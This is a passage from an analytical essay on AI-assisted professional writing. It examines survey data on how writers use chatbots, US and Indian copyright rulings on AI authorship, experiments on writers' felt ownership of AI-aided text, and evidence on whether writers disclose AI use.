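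The Gotham survey shows what writers say they do in ordinary paid work. Far more of its AI users edit generated text than have it published without significant editing, and less than 1% do the latter every day. Bernoff also asked whether they use AI to find flaws and inconsistencies in their own writing, which is closer to having it edit:

| AI users who do this at least sometimes | AI generates text, writer edits it | AI text published without significant editing | AI looks for flaws in the writer's text |
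|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 7% | 51% |
| Advanced users | 90% | 15% | 85% |
| Basic users | 73% | 6% | 58% |
| Dabblers | 43% | 3% | 28% |
| Content marketing writers | 71% | 8% | 56% |
| Non-fiction authors | 64% | 7% | 56% |
| Book ghostwriters | 54% | 5% | 48% |
| Journalists | 48% | 9% | 44% |

Many writers use AI both to draft and to edit. Among the advanced users, 90% do one and 85% do the other, so at least three quarters do both. These writers could give different answers about authorship depending on the job, so "it depends on the extent" may simply describe how their use of AI varies.

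Journalists are the least likely of the four occupations to generate text with AI and then edit it, but the most likely to publish AI-generated text without significant editing. However, fewer than half of the journalists use AI even sometimes, so the 9% is probably a handful of people, and the gap between 9% and 7% could easily be chance.

The 7% figure covers only writing professionals who use AI, and amounts to about 4% of all writing professionals. Bernoff's overview of AI use mistakenly gives it as the share of writing professionals who "have published AI-generated text". The figure also leaves out everyone who edits an AI draft and publishes a text that is still mostly in the AI's words, as the freelancer did with the heavily revised article.

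Writers also decide for themselves what counts as "significant". A freelancer who changed eight words might report the article as significantly edited if one of them corrected a dangerous mistake. The figures count anyone who does something at least sometimes, so they don't show what share of a writer's work is produced in each way.

Allsopp (2026), in *69% of Marketers Are Publishing More AI Content Than Last Year*, presented a newer survey of 301 marketers by Ahrefs, a company that sells AI marketing software. According to Rijo (2026), in *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content*, 7% of the AI users publish mostly unedited AI content, while only 3% of those surveyed trust AI text without a human review. This 7% describes a usual practice, whereas Bernoff's 7% includes people who only occasionally have AI text published without significant editing. The gap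 between 7% and 3% may be partly due to marketers who read the text before publishing it but change nothing. Anyone arguing from control has to decide whether such a review is enough.

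## Sharing authorship with the AI, or ownership with its provider

About 13% of the freelancers on Toloka, roughly 40 people, thought that a text made with a chatbot doesn't simply belong to the user. That could mean that the AI is a co-author, that the AI provider owns the text, or that the text is in the public domain, where anyone may copy it.

Suppose a rival website copies the insulation article. If the article is in the public domain, nobody can object. If it belongs to OpenAI, OpenAI can make both the rival and the freelancer's client take it down. If the chatbot is a co-author, the freelancer can object, but she owes the chatbot part of her earnings.

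### What the 13% had in mind

In question 60, Ivanova and colleagues listed shared authorship separately but combined the other two views in a single answer, that the content should be "public domain or owned by the platform/provider". Respondents who think nobody should own AI text therefore chose the same answer as those who think the provider should. The published data don't separate these two groups, so the share who favour provider ownership could be anything from zero to about 13%.

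The 13% is what remains after subtracting the percentages that Ivanova and colleagues report for the other answers. They describe this remainder as favouring "shared or platform ownership", which leaves out the public domain. In the appendix to the latest version, they give a similar description for question 61, about writing and editing. That description probably belongs to question 60, because none of the five answers to question 61 mentions shared or provider ownership. It also refers to sharing with the "AI platform", whereas the answer on the form was about sharing with the chatbot.

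The answers to question 61 hint at more support for the AI as an author. The 24% who wanted to give AI more credit for writing than for editing had apparently ticked an answer giving the chatbot "more authorship rights" for writing. That is almost twice the share who chose any of the minority views in question 60. At least a tenth of the respondents therefore seem to have granted a chatbot some authorship rights without choosing shared authorship in question 60. Some of them may have been unsure in that question, or may have paid little attention to the word "rights".

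### The case for the AI as a co-author

If a colleague had written 480 of the 800 words in the heavily revised insulation article, most people would call her a co-author, even if the idea wasn't hers. The argument for co-authorship applies the same standard to the chatbot:

1. Anyone or anything that contributes a substantial part of a text's expression, meaning its actual wording, is one of its authors.
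2. The chatbot contributed 480 of the 800 words.
3. So the chatbot is one of the article's authors.

Basing authorship on contribution explains why nobody credits a spell-checker, and it gives equal credit for equal contributions. He and colleagues found that people give an AI less credit than a human colleague for the same work, which a supporter of co-authorship could call a prejudice.

Opponents can reply that authorship involves more than producing words. Co-authors agree to publish together, and a colleague who thinks the article recommends a fire hazard can take her name off it. A chatbot can type that it's happy to share the byline, but it may type the opposite if the freelancer words the request differently. A chatbot also can't be held responsible for mistakes. If it took half the responsibility, the client would have only half a claim against the freelancer when the advice was wrong.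 No client would accept that, so the freelancer would have to answer for the whole article anyway. A chatbot also has no use for a fee or a reputation, so its share would have to go to someone else, most likely its provider, OpenAI, which would then own part of the article.

These objections are a weaker test of who made something than they seem. Mozart died before he finished his Requiem, and his pupil Süssmayr completed it. Mozart never agreed to Süssmayr's version, can't answer for it and gains nothing from it, but Mozart is clearly one of its composers. It seems right to reply that Mozart, unlike a chatbot, could once agree, answer for his work and benefit from it. Even so, the objections are a better reason to deny a chatbot an author's rights and duties than to deny that it wrote the words. A writer can credit ChatGPT with the words in a note without adding it to the byline.

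### Does the owner of the machine own the text?

The argument for provider ownership is that whoever owns a machine owns what it produces, so OpenAI owns the draft its machine produced.

Owning a machine doesn't by itself confer ownership of what someone else makes with it. A rental shop owns its camera, but no one thinks it owns the wedding photographs a customer takes. A defender of provider ownership can say that the shop contributed nothing to the pictures, whereas OpenAI's model supplied the sentences. But that argument depends on contributing the expression rather than owning the machine, so the provider must still explain why the model's contribution counts as its own.

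Comparing ChatGPT to a hired writer doesn't clearly make OpenAI the owner of what ChatGPT writes. A company generally owns what its staff writers produce on the job, but the employer here could just as easily be the freelancer who asks ChatGPT for an article and may pay a subscription for it. Even if OpenAI is more like an agency that lends out a writer, clients who pay an agency for an article normally expect to get the rights to it.

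The comparison also fails legally. An employer gets the copyright because an employee wrote something that the law can protect. Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid* explains that the US Copyright Office has rejected attempts to make an AI an author by treating its output as work for hire or by relying on who owns the device. A contract can't make an AI an author either.

### The rules in the United States

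Only 53 of the 301 respondents lived in the United States, but recent American cases show how courts and officials deal with these views.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and claimed no human contribution. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author has to be human. According to Riverfront Times, the court reasoned that authors must be able to hold property and form intentions, and that they have a lifespan, which determines how long copyright lasts. These reasons partly match the philosophical objections about consent and benefit. American copyright in a joint work normally runs until 70 years after the last surviving author dies, so the insulation article might never come out of copyright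 if a chatbot were its joint author.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court can still consider the requirement of a human author in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

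For now, a chatbot can't be an author under American law, but that doesn't necessarily make the freelancer who uses it one. The appeals court expressly left open how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had claimed no contribution at all.

The Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), people who use AI as an assisting tool don't lose their copyright, while purely AI-generated material gets none. Cases in between depend on the facts. Prompts alone aren't enough, because they "essentially function as instructions" that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The Office also said that the output is unpredictable, so prompt writers lack the necessary control. But people can have copyright in their own expression where it remains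 perceptible in the output, and in the creative way they select, arrange or modify the material.

This suggests different results for the three versions of the insulation article:

- The freelancer wrote the article and the AI tightened it. The copyright is hers, though probably not in the few phrases that came from the AI.
- The AI wrote a draft and she revised it heavily. She has copyright in the 320 words she wrote and probably in the new arrangement, but not in the AI's 480 words taken by themselves. A rival could perhaps cut her passages and publish the rest.
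- The AI wrote a draft and she changed eight words. She probably has no copyright worth mentioning, unless she had supplied detailed notes and her own sentences survive in the result.

So the respondents who chose the public domain were nearly right about purely AI-generated text. The most popular answer, that the writer keeps full ownership and authorship, fits the article that the AI only tightened much better than it fits the other two articles. But a heavily revised article belongs partly to the writer and partly to nobody, which none of the answers to question 60 describes.

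Two pending cases could change which AI-assisted work qualifies for copyright. In one, Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney, much as a freelance writer might send a draft back again and again, then refined it in Photoshop. Allen argues that the US Copyright Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. It adds that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the AI-generated parts. In January 2026, in the Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Allen was still waiting for a ruling in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces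 Another Copyright Test* (2026).

Ankit Sahni's case is closer to that of a writer who asks a chatbot to restyle her own draft. He had an AI tool redo his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration several times, and he sued in May 2026. As IP & Media Law Updates points out, it's hard to say what Sahni should give up, because his photograph is still visible in the result. A freelancer whose structure and examples survive an AI rewrite could make the same argument. But even if Allen or Sahni wins, the court might only tell the Office to examine each case properly, which would leave writers without a general rule.

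### The same picture in India

Thaler also applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in India, this time naming the AI system DABUS as the author. The Registrar of Copyrights rejected the application on 31 August 2026, but for a reason that could help people who use AI. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* (2026), an analysis by an Indian law firm, explains that under Indian law the author of a computer-generated work is the person who "causes the work to be created". The Registrar found that Thaler was that person because he had built and configured the system, chosen the inputs (including his own photographs) and started the process. The Registrar offered him the chance to name himself as the author, and he declined.

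Thaler also suggested that the register could list him as the author and DABUS as the "generator", provided that DABUS was officially recognised. The Registrar refused, mainly on procedural grounds, but left open whether an applicant could ask for a neutral note on how a work came about. Such a note would record the AI's role without giving it the status of an author.

The Indian rule is more generous than the American one, because a person can be the author of a work without having determined its final form. It's harder to apply to a freelancer who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI built and configured the system, while the freelancer supplied the request and started the process. Thaler did all of this himself. Either OpenAI or the freelancer could therefore claim to have caused the article. This gives the provider-ownership view some legal basis in India, though a weak one, and it has none in the United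 States. Intepat stresses that the Registrar based his finding on what Thaler did for this picture and accepted no general rule that the owner of a system owns its output. In *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, Patel (2026) also sees less certainty for people who only prompt, select or edit.

### Owning a text that nobody has copyright in

In early 2025, when the Toloka freelancers answered, the big AI providers did not claim ownership of their chatbots' output. They could have avoided some of this uncertainty by claiming it in their contracts with users. OpenAI's terms of use said that the user owned the output, and transferred to the user whatever rights OpenAI had in it, "if any". Respondents who thought that the text belongs to the provider were therefore crediting OpenAI with ownership that its terms did not claim. Anthropic transferred its rights in a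 similar way, and Google promised not to claim ownership of original content that its services generated. Providers revise these terms often, so a writer would need to check the version that applies to her account.

The words "if any" show that a text can belong to the user under a contract even when nobody holds the copyright. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright applies to everyone. If the freelancer sells the article with eight changed words, OpenAI can't demand a share, because it has given up any claim. But the rival website has no contract with OpenAI or with her, so it can probably copy the article. OpenAI's terms also warned that other users might get similar output, and gave her no rights in theirs.

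A writer's contract with her client can take away any copyright she has left. In the United States, a company normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their job, while a freelancer keeps hers unless she signs it away. Many clients ask freelancers to do so, and a writer who agrees may not own the copyright even in an article she wrote without AI.

A client may not get much from a writer who used AI, since the writer can only hand over rights that exist. If her contract promises the client exclusive rights to an article about insulation, and the AI wrote nearly all of it, she may have promised something she can't deliver. The client could find out only when a competitor publishes the same text.

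When freelancers who routinely sign away their rights said that they "retain full ownership and authorship", many of them probably meant that they had made the work, or that the chatbot had no claim to it. They can hardly have meant that their contracts let them keep the rights.

### How much writers worry about copyright

In the Gotham survey, 35% of the writing professionals were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated text can't be copyrighted, the lowest figure among the eight concerns Bernoff listed. 81% were that concerned about AI developers training their systems on copyrighted text without permission. Writers evidently worry more about losing control of their own work than about lacking rights to text a chatbot wrote for them.

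Advanced users have the most AI-generated text to protect, but only 25% of them were concerned, about the same as basic users (24%), compared with 38% of dabblers and 41% of nonusers. Nonusers were also more worried than advanced users about the other seven problems on the list, so their answers here may largely reflect a general dislike of AI.

Many regular users may have little reason to care about copyright. A ghostwriter or content marketer who hands over all rights on delivery loses nothing directly if those rights turn out to be worthless, unless the client complains. Some may assume that their editing is enough to secure the copyright. A writer who thinks machine-made text doesn't deserve protection would be pleased that it has none.

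## Feeling that a text is one's own and signing it

Felt ownership of a text and the claim to be its author can each occur without the other. A ghostwriter may feel that a text is hers without ever claiming it in public, while someone who buys a birthday card with a printed verse signs it without feeling that he wrote it. A freelancer who uses a chatbot could end up in either position.

Ivanova and colleagues asked the freelancers on Toloka only about claiming authorship, not about feeling that the text was their own. Most of the evidence on that feeling comes from experiments, and most of the participants don't write for a living.

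### Where the feeling comes from

In 2001, the organisational researchers Pierce, Kostova and Dirks proposed a theory of psychological ownership, in which people come to feel that something is theirs by putting work into it, getting to know it closely or controlling it. Carrera and colleagues found all three in their interviews with writers. One poet said he would need to have "sweated it out" before he could call a text his own, and wondered whether this was some Calvinism he had absorbed. A novelist who had used the chat version compared it to the children's game in which players take turns adding a sentence to a story. She no longer considered herself the author because the AI had put its own language directly into the text.

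A chatbot that drafts the insulation article weakens all three sources at once. The freelancer does less work. She knows the subject less well because she never reads the reports on damp that she would have needed for her own draft. The chatbot also picks the examples. If the article then feels less like hers, she may not be able to tell which of these changes made the difference. An experiment that only compares writing with and without AI can't separate their effects either.

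### How researchers measure it

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked writers to rate from 1 to 7 how much ownership they felt over the content, how responsible they felt for the text, how much personal connection they felt to it, and how much emotional connection. Each writer's score is the average of the four ratings.

Suppose the freelancer writes the insulation article without AI and answers 6 for ownership, 7 for responsibility, 3 for personal connection and 2 for emotional connection. Her score is the average, 4.5. A job applicant who answers 4, 4, 5 and 5 about a letter written with a chatbot's help also scores 4.5, although he feels much less responsible for it than she does for her article. Paid writing is often about things the writer doesn't care about, so a professional could get a middling score for a text in which she chose every word. The relevant measure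 is how much her score changes when she does the same kind of job with AI.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) relied on a single question about ownership, "To whom should this text belong", which participants answered by moving a slider between "me" and "AI". The word "should" makes this partly a question about what is fair. A person may feel no attachment to a text and still think it should belong to her, since the AI has no use for it. Participants also had no way to say on the slider that the text belonged to both or to neither. Draxler and colleagues note that no established method existed at the time, so they made their own scales.

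### The AI ghostwriter effect

In July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Draxler and colleagues had 30 native English speakers each produce four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. The participants were recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They wrote one postcard entirely by themselves. For another, they could change up to 30 words of a draft by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For a third, they chose among three GPT-3 postcards, and for the last, they accepted the only one they were given.

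Participants then uploaded each postcard to a website that looked like a blog. The upload form had an author field where they could type anything.

On the slider, participants did not treat themselves as the owners of AI-generated text, but they often left the AI out of the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, because people used the AI like a ghostwriter, without crediting it. The more influence participants had over a postcard, the more they felt it was theirs.

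The result is less surprising given that people sign postcards to say who is sending them, and a participant could easily have read "author" as "sender". Nobody's income or reputation depended on the answer. OpenAI also told users in its guidelines at the time to publish GPT-3 texts under their own name or their company's, and to state that AI had generated the content. A participant who typed only her name had followed the first instruction but not the second.

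Another experiment, with 96 people, compared AI with human ghostwriters. When participants believed the ghostwriter was human, they were more likely to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter and more willing to credit the ghostwriter, according to the summary by Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) in *AnchoredAI*. But the gap between who owned the text and who got the credit was wider for human ghostwriters than for AI. People gave similar reasons for claiming authorship in both cases.

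This suggests that leaving out the AI is partly an old habit, since people already signed texts that others had written for them and made excuses for it. The omission also fits the finding by He and colleagues that people give an AI less credit than a colleague for equivalent work. Someone who thinks the AI deserves little credit is unlikely to feel that she is taking anything from it.

### How much of the feeling is lost

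In another early experiment, reported in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), participants were willing to give up part of their payment for AI help, especially when the AI generated content. According to Ivanova and colleagues' summary of the study, help with content also lowered participants' sense of ownership and their pride in the result. The AI's role seems to matter too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people feel less ownership when the AI acts as a writer than when it acts as an editor.

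In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) varied how much people wrote before the AI took over. Participants prompted the AI for short stories, and those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership and reported thinking more deeply about their stories. The benefit levelled off as the prompt approached the length of the story, according to Lou and colleagues.

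By then the writer has lost much of the saving in typing that made the chatbot attractive. The 800-word insulation article would need a prompt of several hundred words, which may still be worth it if the prompt can be rough notes. The result also doesn't show whether the extra work or the extra detail restored the feeling that the text was her own, since a longer prompt usually produces a text closer to what the writer had in mind.

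In a more recent study, from autumn 2025, Zhang and colleagues had 176 people with at least an undergraduate degree, again from Prolific, write three texts of 200 words or more. Participants wrote a business email without AI, a proposal for a product feature with AI suggestions on request, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same AI presented as a coach for style and tone. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by the time of the study.

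Participants rated their sense of ownership at about 5.6 out of 7 on average for the email. The average was 1.03 points lower than that for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Both lower averages were still above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant felt that the proposal and cover letter were more her own than not.

The drop is striking because participants kept so much control. The AI made suggestions only when asked, never more than a sentence at a time, and participants could ignore or rewrite them. These suggestions made up only about 30% of the finished texts. Participants also took about as long as they did for the email, but they rated their mental effort about 0.9 points lower on a 7-point scale and made roughly half as many edits. Reducing effort may be enough to weaken the feeling that a text is one's own, even when the writer decides what stays in.

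Participants were nonetheless more satisfied with the texts they felt less attached to. Satisfaction averaged about 4.8 out of 7 for the email, 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter. Zhang and colleagues say little about this, but it matters for anyone who writes for money. A freelancer may gladly accept feeling less attached to a product description if she likes the draft better and finds it easier to write. The result is worse if she also feels less responsible and checks the facts less carefully. We can't tell from the average ownership score whether participants felt less responsible, because it combines responsibility with emotional connection.

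The design's one serious weakness is that it paired each kind of AI help with a different kind of text (an email, a proposal or a cover letter). People might feel less attached to a proposal for an imaginary feature than to an email, even if they wrote both alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading the figures as the effect of AI help in general. The drop is in the same direction as in the earlier experiments, but its size is uncertain.

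### Designs that preserve the feeling

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether suggestions in the writer's own style would help writers feel that the text was theirs. Half the participants submitted a writing sample. The model extracted five features of style from each sample, such as tone and sentence structure, and the system instructed the model to follow them. The table shows how much felt ownership differed from the same group's rating for email, in points on the 7-point scale.

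| | Proposal with AI suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Without personal style | −1.15 | −1.23 |
| With personal style | −0.91 | −0.47 |

Presenting the AI as a coach had no effect by itself. Adding personal style reversed most of the loss for the cover letter, and the remaining 0.47 points could be due to chance. The improvement for the proposal was much smaller and could also be due to chance.

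Zhang and colleagues report that personal style had an overall benefit of 0.43 points across the AI-assisted tasks. But their calculation includes the email task, in which nobody got suggestions and the two groups hardly differed. Their more detailed analysis implies a benefit of about 0.34 points for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter.

The drafts suggest why style matters. Without a writing sample, the AI kept offering stock phrases about an "innovative mindset" and the company's vision, and sometimes made applicants sound more confident than they did in the surrounding sentences. With a sample, it matched the writer's formality and rhythm. Participants in that group accepted slightly more AI text but still felt more ownership, so the feeling probably doesn't depend only on how many words a person typed.

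Draxler and colleagues had found no such benefit. They trained GPT-3 on the writing of half their participants and gave the other half the ordinary model, but told everyone that the AI was personalised. Personalisation made no difference to the ghostwriter effect, possibly because it was weak. The personalised postcards scored 0.77 out of 1 for similarity to the participant's own writing, and the others scored 0.72. With only 15 people in each group, a modest benefit would also have been easy to miss.

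In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only the personalised group handed in a writing sample, so those participants may also have felt closer to the suggestions because they expected them to sound like their own writing. Draxler and colleagues ruled this out by telling both groups the same thing. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a sample from everyone, but having the AI ignore half of the samples, would show how much of the benefit comes from the style itself.

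Other designs leave more of the writing to the writer. Lou and colleagues built a system that attaches AI comments to particular passages, much as a human editor does in the margin. Compared with people who got feedback in a chat window, its users revised in a more targeted way and felt more control and ownership. They also had to think harder. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* builds on the finding about prompts by adding small obstacles to the interface that encourage people to write longer ones. Hoque and colleagues (2024) built a tool that keeps track of which text came from the AI. Carrera and colleagues report that this increased writers' sense of ownership by making them think about what the AI had contributed.

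Most of these designs add work that the writer could have skipped. That suits a novelist who wants the book to feel like her own, but a freelancer with four product descriptions due by noon would probably turn these features off. Style matching takes her almost no effort once she has supplied a sample, so it is the most likely of these ideas to stay in use in paid work.

### Does professional control protect the feeling?

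Ivanova and colleagues argue that professionals are a special case because the editorial control that leads the freelancers on Toloka to claim authorship also reduces the loss that Li and colleagues found. Their main evidence is that nearly half the respondents claimed full ownership and authorship.

The survey can't show that control protects writers' feeling that a text is their own, because it never measured that feeling. In Question 60, respondents judged AI-assisted content in general, but they were never asked how attached they felt to a particular text or how proud they were of it. Someone would have to measure the feeling in professionals when they write with and without AI.

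The same figure could also be a sign of the ghostwriter effect. Draxler and colleagues found a gap between ownership and authorship only because they asked about each separately. Freelancers who sign their AI-assisted work out of habit, but feel little ownership of it, could also have ticked the answer that claims full authorship. Ivanova and colleagues say that their freelancers settled an ambiguity in favour of full authorship more often than the participants in the postcard experiment did. But the ghostwriter effect doesn't depend on ambiguity, since a person can be quite sure that the AI wrote the postcard and still put her own name on it.

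The questionnaire did touch on this feeling in a question about the limitations of chatbots. One option was the loss of personal voice, described as texts that seem less authentic. Ivanova and colleagues say that over 60% of writers reported this and four other limitations. That figure can't apply to each limitation separately, because respondents could tick at most three, and five shares above 60% would add up to more than 300%. Still, loss of voice was evidently a common complaint. One respondent wrote that texts start to sound "correct yet missing a soul". But such answers describe what chatbots produce, and a writer who dislikes a chatbot's draft may still like the version she made from it.

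Control seems to help somewhat, since participants in the postcard experiment felt more ownership when they had more influence. But the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a limit, because their participants could accept or reject every sentence and still felt less ownership than they had for the email. Professionals might use that control better, and an experienced editor might have rewritten suggestions that the participants let through. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out this plausible objection. They asked participants whether they were professional writers, but the comparison they report by experience is about earlier use of writing aids such as spell-checkers and autocomplete, which made no meaningful difference.

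The experiments are also a poor guide to how professionals would score, because using AI could weaken their attachment to a text either less or more than it did for the participants. A copywriter who has written 300 product descriptions may feel so little attachment to the next one that using AI hardly changes it. She is also used to handing over her work and seeing clients change it. But a writer who has spent twenty years on her style may mind an AI-written sentence more than a participant on Prolific would. In the interviews by Carrera and colleagues, one novelist found the AI's text so unlike his own style that he couldn't claim any ownership of the result. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time, and a closer imitation of his style might have bothered him less.

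Better models could strengthen or weaken a writer's feeling that a text is her own. A draft that already sounds like her may feel more like hers. But it also leaves her less to fix, so the poet who wanted to sweat over his text would have even less reason to call it his.

Kobiella and colleagues came closer to real work with a two-week diary study of young professionals who used ChatGPT. Lou and colleagues report that some participants were more satisfied and produced more creative work, while others felt less ownership and thought the results mediocre. According to Carrera and colleagues, participants' sense of ownership depended on how central they thought their own contribution was. So two professionals with the same control over a draft may differ in how much they feel it is theirs, depending on whether they think the idea, the interviews or the wording mattered most.

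A client paid one of the writers interviewed by Hwang and colleagues to give AI-generated informational text a "human voice". This job would be a good test of the claim that control over revision protects a writer's feeling that a text is their own, because the writer could change any sentence but hadn't chosen the subject matter or done the research. If the claim is right, the finished text should feel as much the writer's own as one written from scratch. If it doesn't, the feeling must depend on the work and knowledge that go into a first draft, and a freelancer who starts from a chatbot's draft gives up part of both.

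## Whether writers would disclose AI use

It matters whom a writer tells about using AI. The client who paid a writer to give AI-generated text a "human voice" had supplied the text and knew about the AI, but the people who later read it probably didn't. If a freelancer tells her client that ChatGPT drafted an article, the client may offer less for the next one. If a novelist tells her publisher, the publisher may point to a contract that promises original work. Telling readers requires a note in the published text, and a freelancer usually can't decide whether her client prints one.

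Some surveys measure whether writers think disclosure is necessary, which can differ from both what they say they would do and what they actually do. A ghostwriter may believe that every AI-drafted book should carry a label but not disclose that she used AI to draft her latest one, because it will appear under someone else's name. Another writer may see no need for labels but tell a client that she used a chatbot because he asked.

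### What writers say

In question 62, Ivanova and colleagues asked 301 freelancers on Toloka whether they would disclose that they had co-created a piece of work with a chatbot if the project had no policy on AI. Respondents could answer only yes or no. Of the 301, 64% said yes, leaving 36%, or about 108 people, who would not disclose.

The 64% probably overstates how many of these freelancers disclose AI use. They risked nothing by answering yes, but could lose a commission by telling a real client. Yes also sounds more honest, and they were answering in a paid task on the platform that supplies their work. The form had no option such as "sometimes" or "if the client asks", so writers in between had to choose yes or no, and probably chose yes.

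The share among actual chatbot users could be quite different. The published percentages are consistent with anything from about 51%, if all 81 nonusers said yes, to about 88%, if all 81 said no.

Ivanova and colleagues describe the 64% as writers who would voluntarily reveal "AI use". But the question uses the word "co-created", which suggests a bigger role for the chatbot than supplying five headlines, and a writer who would disclose an AI draft might not think to mention the headlines. The question also doesn't specify an audience, though most respondents probably imagined telling the client, since it refers to a work project.

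Some of these writers seem to want to hide their AI use. One type of user that Ivanova and colleagues identified runs AI output through detectors and "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to read as if a person wrote it. People commonly use humanizers to get past detectors, though some may only want less stilted prose. About half the respondents also worried that someone might flag AI-generated content as plagiarised. That fear could lead a writer to tell the client early, or to hide the use of a chatbot more carefully.

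In the Gotham survey, Bernoff asked about a general rule instead of respondents' own behaviour. The table shows how many of the 1,190 writing professionals agreed, strongly or somewhat, that content should always be labelled.

| | AI-generated content | Content generated with the aid of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All writing professionals | 82% | 60% |
| Advanced users | 55% | 25% |
| Basic users | 69% | 35% |
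| Dabblers | 84% | 52% |
| Nonusers | 97% | 91% |

Nonusers hardly distinguish between labelling AI-generated content and labelling AI-aided content. All the fiction authors who don't use AI wanted labels on AI-generated content. Among advanced users, support falls by more than half when the label would apply to AI-aided text, which most of them produce. The simplest explanation is self-interest. A labelling rule would hardly burden nonusers and might even bring them clients, while advanced users would have to label much of their own work. But advanced users may also know better how little readers learn from the label "with the aid of AI".

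A writer who disagrees that AI-aided content should *always* carry a label may still disclose AI use often, so the 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of advanced users hide it.

### What writers do

The clearest evidence of what writers do about disclosure comes from authors who sell directly to readers. In 2025, BookBub, a company that promotes books, received 1,229 responses to its *How Authors Are Thinking About AI Survey*. About 45% of the authors used generative AI, and 74% of those users did not disclose it to readers. The other 26% mostly disclosed it in a newsletter, on social media, or on their website or blog, where someone looking at the book in a shop would not see it.

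Many authors who didn't disclose their AI use had little to disclose about the text itself. Research was the most common use, reported by 81% of AI users, followed by marketing materials and outlining. One author said nothing to readers because AI only helped with social media posts, research and schedules. Another listed other help that readers aren't told about, including a grammar-checking app, the *Chicago Manual of Style* and the book's editors. A third said, "Honestly it's no one's business if I use AI," and compared the chatbot to a ghostwriter, whom many authors don't mention either.

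In the Toloka survey, 64% of freelancers said they would disclose AI use, while 26% of BookBub's AI users do disclose it. This gap doesn't show that writers fail to disclose after saying they would, because the freelancers probably had clients in mind and BookBub's respondents were answering about readers. BookBub's respondents were mostly self-published novelists, 59% of whom wrote romance. Holloway (2025), in *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use*, thinks they resemble a sizeable part of the independent authors' market, but they have little in common with someone writing training data for a chatbot.

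Audits examine published text instead of relying on what writers report. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that detects AI text, to check 186,507 online articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI.

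Detection errors can't explain much of this. Pangram's makers, some of whom took part in the study, report an error rate of about 0.001% for human-written news, while outside researchers found 0.08%. Even at the higher rate, Pangram would wrongly flag only about 150 of the 186,507 articles, and it flagged roughly 17,000. With a sample of 200, the true share of flagged articles with a disclosure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%, which is still low.

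The audit can't show who didn't disclose AI use. A reporter might have told her editor, who then ran the article without a note, or an editor might have used AI on copy that the reporter had written alone. Some of the flagged text also came from people who don't work for a newspaper. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles, and many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests such as senators and chief executives. Some publishers do tell readers about routine AI use, as Advance Publications does in its weather reports.

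*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres that Amazon sold between 2023 and 2026, and found that none disclosed whether it contained AI text. A large share had substantial AI text, which the researchers defined as more than 25%. The books in which the detector found no AI had no disclosure either, so readers can't tell from a missing disclosure whether a book contains AI text. Books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, but their share of sales grew, and they displaced books without any AI text from top positions.

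### What readers expect

Most readers say they want to know whether a writer used AI, though the share depends on the kind of text. Trusting News, an organisation that works on trust in journalism, found that 93.8% of more than 6,000 news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The figure is lower for books. Black Château Enterprises (2025), a publicity firm, commissioned a YouGov poll and reported that 56% of Americans want to know before they start reading whether an author used AI.

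Unlike such polls, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* puts the same question from both the writer's and the reader's side. In August 2025, Fang, Wen and Lee showed each of 727 American adults one short description of a person who had used AI to write something. Participants imagined being either the writer or a reader, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. In every description, AI was not explicitly forbidden.

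The text could be for evaluation (such as a cover letter), for learning (such as a software tutorial) or for entertainment (such as a science fiction story). The descriptions also varied in four ways:

- **Replaceability:** whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI.
- **Effortfulness:** whether the writer put in a lot of time and effort despite the AI's help.
- **Intentionality:** whether the writer had a concrete plan and steered the AI towards it, or let the AI take the lead.
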